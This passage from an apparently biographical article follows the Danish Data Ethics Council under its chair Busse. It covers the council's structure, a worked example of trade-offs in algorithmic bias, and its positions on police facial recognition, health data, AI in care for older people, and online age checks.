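For 2022, he listed a practical guide to data ethics, teaching material for schools, a workshop on surveillance at work, a survey of Danes' attitudes to sharing data, and recommendations on facial recognition. The recommendations were apparently still in progress, since the 2022 report from Nationalt Center for Etik, the council's secretariat from that year, lists a background paper and a workshop on facial recognition but no recommendations.

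According to the same report, the Data Ethics Council held five ordinary meetings and a summer seminar in 2022, while the older Danish Council on Ethics, which deals with health and biotechnology, held 11 meetings. The Data Ethics Council received 29 consultation letters and answered five, so it sometimes stayed silent on bills even when it was consulted. It reached its largest audience, nearly a million Danes by the centre's count, with a campaign to make parents think about their children's digital lives. The council also published a tool for data ethics impact assessments, the kind of analysis it later found missing from the PET bill.

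Busse's priorities for 2023 included recommendations on generative AI such as ChatGPT, which was then two months old. The council also planned to look at data-driven management, municipal digital projects and the green transition, and to follow work on data ethics abroad more closely.

### New members, a new ministry and a second term

By 2022 the council had grown from 12 seats to 15. The Legal Affairs Committee nominated three members instead of two, and the finance, justice and business ministers jointly filled two new seats. The finance minister had also taken over the innovation minister's three appointments.

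DK Nyt reported that these ministers jointly appointed Eik Møller, chief executive of Ballerup municipality, and Arne Grevsen, vice-chair of the trade union confederation Fagbevægelsens Hovedorganisation. Møller expected the council to pay more attention to the dilemmas that municipalities face. He thought data ethics mattered most where a digital system had to help citizens as well as make staff more efficient. He also hoped to find better ways for municipalities to apply the EU's data protection rules, a task he called colossal.

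The National Center for Ethics opened on 1 January 2022, and a royal resolution transferred the council to it. The centre also serves the Danish Council on Ethics and the national and medical research ethics committees. The centre explained the change by saying that new ethical questions increasingly span health, data and research.

This made the council an independent institution under the Interior and Health Ministry, although the justice, business and finance ministers still appointed its members. The move took its staff out of the three ministries that had supplied the first secretariat, but the potential conflict remained because health authorities use a great deal of sensitive data. In October 2022 the council answered a consultation from the health ministry on making health data easier to use in research.

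Nationalt Center for Etik's *Årsrapport 2024* (2025) and *Årsrapport 2025* (2026) both still list the council among the four independent bodies that the centre supports. The centre's director signed the second report on 10 March 2026.

A four-year term from April 2019 would have ended in 2023, but Busse was still chair on 11 September 2026, when Dataetisk Råd's *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (2026) quoted him. He had therefore almost certainly received his one extension, although the sources consulted include no announcement of it. They also contain nothing about the chair after 11 September 2026. If the 2019 limit still applies, his second term should end in 2027.

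## What Busse has said as chair about algorithms and AI

Busse has said fairly little about AI in his own name. He commented on algorithmic bias in a press release, presented slides on health data to parliament, and signed some of the council's texts as chair. The council's other advice is the joint work of up to 15 members, so it does not show what he personally thinks.

### Algorithmic bias

On 11 September 2026 the council published an explainer on algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how an algorithm treats groups of people. It wrote the explainer with Professor Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and CEPDISC, a centre at Aarhus University that studies discrimination.

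In the press release from Dataetisk Råd, Busse called algorithmic bias one of the most complex problems in data ethics today and said there was no simple way to remove it. He said authorities and companies therefore had to understand which forms of bias they were accepting and avoiding when they started using an algorithm. He thought the important question was "which forms of bias we as a society are willing to live with", and rarely whether an algorithm has bias.

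The council as a whole listed four ways in which bias can arise:

- The algorithm uses data about groups.
- Its assessments differ between groups.
- It is more precise for one group than for another.
- It makes different kinds of errors for different groups.

Its examples were algorithms that assess which vulnerable citizens most need support, help diagnose cancer or sort job applications. All of them can treat groups differently without data on a person's sex, age or ethnicity, because other information, such as an address or work history, can be closely enough related to these traits to have the same effect.

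The council says that removing every form of bias at once is often difficult and sometimes impossible, because a measure against one form can make another worse. In an invented example, an employment agency uses a tool to flag newly unemployed people who are likely to stay out of work for a long time. It uses the tool on two groups of 100 people, and long-term unemployment is more common in the first group.

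| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will become long-term unemployed | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged by the tool | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Others, wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| All flags | 50 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |

The tool finds the same share of the people at risk in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable in both. But among people who would soon have found a job, those in the first group are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in the second.

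The agency could try to even this out by flagging more people in the second group. If it wrongly flagged 16 of the 80 there, the rate would be 20% in both groups. But then only 16 of its 32 flags in the second group would be right, so a flag would be much less reliable there than in the first group. The agency could instead flag fewer people in the first group, but unless the tool got better at identifying who is at risk, it would miss more of them.

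The reason is a fixed relationship between the numbers. If *p* is the share of a group who will become long-term unemployed, *s* the share of them the tool finds and *v* the share of its flags that are right, then:

wrongly flagged share of the others = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

Because *s* and *v* are the same for both groups, the result depends only on *p*. It is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for the second. As long as *p* differs, a tool that finds anyone can be equal on all three measures only if it never flags anyone wrongly. Deleting ethnicity from the data would not change this.

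Which inequality is worse depends on what a flag leads to. If it brings extra help, at-risk people lose out when the tool misses them, which happens to 20% of them in both groups. If it brings more compulsory meetings, the tool puts a heavier burden on the first group. This supports Busse's view that somebody has to choose, but some biases can be avoided. If a cancer tool misses more tumours in one group because its developers had too few images of that group, adding images could help these patients without harming anyone else.

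### Lawful but not necessarily defensible

The council also used the real case of a profiling tool at the Danish Agency for Labour Market and Recruitment. The tool estimated newly unemployed people's risk of long-term unemployment, based partly on whether they were of "non-Western origin". In 2022 the Equal Treatment Board (Ligebehandlingsnævnet), which decides discrimination complaints, found that the tool did not discriminate unlawfully.

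Dataetisk Råd did not dispute the decision, but concluded from it that a lawful use of data is not necessarily ethically defensible. The case illustrates this well because the tool openly used origin, so it clearly treated groups differently, and the board's legal decision does not settle whether that was acceptable. Someone could defend the tool by saying that origin made its predictions more accurate and helped the agency reach people early. Someone else could object that it judged individuals by a statistic about people with a similar background.

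In the press release, the council did not settle the matter either, and it did not call the tool indefensible. Busse also framed the choice more than he answered it when he asked which biases society will accept. His question leaves open who should decide for society, which matters most to the people the tool flags.

### Police use of facial recognition

The council gave a much more definite answer on facial recognition. On 3 December 2025 it published a report concluding that police use of the technology could be defensible, but only in four narrow situations. Biometric Update's *Denmark announces increased budget for policing, including facial recognition* lists them as:

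- automated passport control
- recognising victims in child sexual abuse material
- searching afterwards in material in the public domain
- searching afterwards in images from relevant people.

The council wanted a clear ban on the most intrusive uses of facial recognition, including real-time use in public spaces. It also wanted to stop the police from using the technology to identify a person they are dealing with face to face. Where the police did use it, the council said it should supplement human judgement, not replace it. These are the council's joint positions, and the sources consulted contain no comment by Busse himself on the report.

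The line the council drew has a technical basis. In slides for parliament's digitalisation committee, Birgitte Arent Eiriksson, director of the think tank Justitia, distinguished between verifying one person, as typically happens at passport control, and identifying one person among many. She also distinguished searches of existing recordings from real-time use, in which a system continuously picks out faces from live footage and compares them with a database. A real-time system therefore has to process the faces of everyone who walks past to find the few the police are looking for. Eiriksson put the number of cameras in Denmark at about 1.5 million and warned that constant surveillance could discourage people from demonstrating or speaking freely.

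The Danish Institute for Human Rights, where Busse later became legal director, had raised a similar concern in *Politiets brug af ansigtsgenkendelse i det offentlige rum* (2024), which called police use of facial recognition a serious intrusion into privacy and data protection. By then, the government had said it was important that the police could use the technology in public places. The government did not think it had to involve parliament in every use.

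Justitia also wanted a ban on real-time use. If politicians decided to allow it anyway, Justitia wanted it limited to cases of imminent danger to life. It preferred national rules, partly because the EU AI Act's limits on police use do not apply in Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU justice policy. The council's proposed ban would fill that gap in the law.

Justitia and the council set different limits on searches in existing recordings. The council's four situations depend on the type of material and what the police are doing with it. Eiriksson wanted to allow such searches only with a court order, and only for crimes that endanger people and carry a possible sentence of at least eight years. Her test has the advantage that a court could check it in each case.

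The council published its report more than a year after the main political decision. In 2024 the government and several other parties agreed to let the police use facial recognition in investigations, but not in real time. Justice Minister Peter Hummelgaard argued that the police needed the means to solve serious crimes, according to Ritzau's *Danish police granted facial recognition use*. The agreement covered recognising victims of child sexual abuse and searching for suspects in serious violent crimes. *Politiets brug af ansigtsgenkendelse*, a law journal article, examines these two uses. The council's list also includes recognising victims, and one of the last two situations on it may cover searches for suspects in existing recordings.

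The police had also been testing the technology since March 2025, after a rise in gang violence. The council had taken up the issue of facial recognition in 2022, before the political agreement.

The sources consulted contain no direct reply to the council from the police or the minister. Hummelgaard has stressed that the pilot does not use real-time recognition. This fits the council's advice, but the advice is unlikely to be the reason, because the 2024 agreement had already excluded real-time use. In the same month as the report, he announced more money for the police and wider use of facial recognition, but did not explain what the wider use would be.

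The police did answer a related criticism from Datatilsynet, the data protection agency. The agency responded to the police's assessment of the pilot's consequences in *Politiets brug af ansigtsgenkendelse til retshåndhævende formål*. According to Biometric Update, it wanted to know exactly which crimes could justify a search. The police rules named murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault and rape, but also "similar violations". The police replied that they could not give a complete list because they had to be able to use the technology for other serious and dangerous crimes, such as those with several perpetrators or particularly dangerous methods.

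The police have a point, since no list can anticipate every dangerous crime. But an open category lets them widen their own powers case by case, which is hard to reconcile with the council's demand for narrow, clearly defined uses.

The council had raised a broader objection to police surveillance in June 2025, when it assessed a bill that would give the intelligence service PET extensive access to automated tools. The government argued that PET needed effective digital tools because of the high threat level, but the council found serious ethical problems in the bill.

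### Health data and care for older people

On 12 April 2023 two parliamentary committees held an open hearing on the use of health data. Busse (2023), in *Åben høring om anvendelse af sundhedsdata*, showed ten values from data ethics and chose five for health data:

- **Privacy:** authorities should consider which data they need and how sensitive they are, share as little as possible and keep nothing longer than strictly necessary.
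- **Self-determination:** people should control which data others collect about them, for what purpose and in which contexts.
- **Transparency:** people should have access to their own data and clear information about its use, and whoever uses it should be able to explain and justify the patterns behind a result.
- **Freedom:** the use of data should respect basic freedoms such as those of expression, religion and assembly.
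- **Dignity:** nobody should use data to harm an individual, and people should come before commercial and institutional interests.

Legal protection, his main concern as citizens' advisor, was among the ten values but not the five. The omission has little significance, because access to one's own data and an explanation of how others use it are close to the rights he defended in Copenhagen.

Taken literally, the five values are hard to satisfy together. A hospital cannot give every patient full control over the use of old records and also let researchers study the whole population. The slides give no guidance on weighing one value against another. In a joint letter with the Danish Council on Ethics, the Data Ethics Council pointed to AI analysis without direct access to the data as one way to ease this conflict. The councils' example was secure multi-party computation, which lets several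 parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. They also warned that good research would become harder in Denmark if people lost trust in how others used their health data.

The council had to weigh these values when the government drafted a law on AI in care for older people. The draft would let the minister for older people set rules allowing municipalities to develop and use AI, including with health data and other confidential information. Busse signed the council's response on 16 December 2025.

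Dataetisk Råd welcomed a clear legal basis for AI in this area but objected mainly to how much power parliament would hand over to the minister. It thought this power would in effect replace people's consent, because municipalities could, without the person knowing, reuse sensitive information they had collected for something else. The council wanted parliament to keep some control, for example by requiring the minister to consult the relevant committees before making rules.

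The council also wanted municipalities' AI systems to have a documented benefit, mainly for citizens or staff, and to be a proportionate answer to the problem compared with the alternatives. It thought municipalities should keep checking whether a system worked and decide in advance when they would stop a project. They should also be able to explain what a system does, why they use it and what consequences it can have.

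The draft did not allow AI to make decisions automatically, which the council considered good for legal protection, but it did allow profiling to support decisions. The council warned that profiling could influence decisions indirectly and asked for safeguards against bias, stigma and *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much. Automation bias is a serious concern because a busy employee who nearly always accepts the computer's suggestion is not really making the decision.

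Busse had taken a more open position on a related question in January 2024. In a signed foreword to a report on employee data (Dataetisk Råd, 2024), he wrote that the pros and cons of automated decision support had to be judged case by case against both purely human and fully automated decisions.

On 21 January 2026 the council published the response on care for older people together with one on health data, under a headline calling for a stop to broad access to health data. The headline is blunter than the response on care for older people, which asks for limits and safeguards but supports the purpose of the law.

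### Age checks, young people and a tool for staff

On 24 October 2025 the council published six recommendations on checking people's ages online. It called age verification a necessary step, but wanted a method that protected children while respecting everyone's privacy. A website cannot pick out the children without also checking the adults, so a badly designed system could make everyone identify themselves. The council's November 2023 advice on children's online lives had focused on enforcement, recommending stronger supervisory authorities and courts to enforce existing laws against problems such as fake nude images, identity theft and manipulative design.

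In January 2026 the council reported on conversations about AI with more than 500 young people at the 2025 Ungdommens Folkemøde, a democracy festival for young people. They described AI as useful, but no replacement for their own effort, responsibility and personal voice. The council thought this gave a more nuanced picture than the public debate often does. The participants had come to a political festival and agreed to talk to an ethics council, so they had probably thought more about AI than young Danes in general.

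The most practical of these projects was an online tool the council launched on 30 June 2026. It helps health and welfare staff systematically discuss the ethical dilemmas in their own AI projects. It probably builds on the council's 2025 project on responsible AI in the same sector, which was also the basis for its response on care for older people.

### Has anyone followed the advice?

The sources consulted contain no clear case of the government changing a law or stopping an AI project because of the council. The closest example is from 2025, when the digital minister agreed in principle that authorities should start with low-risk uses of generative AI.

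Parliament has shown more interest. In early 2025 its digitalisation committee asked for the council's views on a bill against sexually abusive material, although the council was not on the government's consultation list. The council replied in *Høring over udkast til lovforslag til lov om ændring af straffeloven* (Dataetisk Råd, 2025). The request shows that some politicians wanted the council's advice, but it doesn't show that they followed it.

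Two months later, the health minister declined to involve the council in new rules on using health data for decision support and AI development. Kirsten Normann Andersen, an MP for the Socialist People's Party, had asked whether she would. Andersen pointed out that a political agreement on health reform and a life science strategy, both from November 2024, had envisaged involving the council in work on digital solutions. Løhde (2025), in *L 182*, replied that data protection law already required safeguards such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, and limits on how much data authorities may use. Her ministry would write the rules in close cooperation with Datatilsynet, so she saw no need to involve the Data Ethics Council.

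Løhde answered by explaining how the ministry would protect the data, but did not address whether using it to develop AI is justified, which is the question the council deals with.

The dispute over human control continued in September 2026, when the government had a new draft law to make it easier for public authorities to use AI on citizens' information and as support in casework. Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026) reported criticism that the draft did not require clearly enough that people stay in control, and an expert called the draft dangerous and said it invited unlawful practice. The council had raised much the same problem about care for older people nine months earlier. If the critics are right, the government had not applied the council's point to its wider plans for AI.

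### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

The sources consulted contain no statement by Busse about catastrophic risks from AI or about people losing control of advanced systems. The control discussed in the council's texts is a caseworker's ability to disagree with a computer, a parliament's ability to check a minister or a patient's ability to decide about their own data.

This silence does not show that Busse thinks the larger risks are minor, because most of the council's advice responds to technology that Danish authorities already use or plan to use. But the council can choose its own subjects, so its terms would have allowed him to raise those risks.
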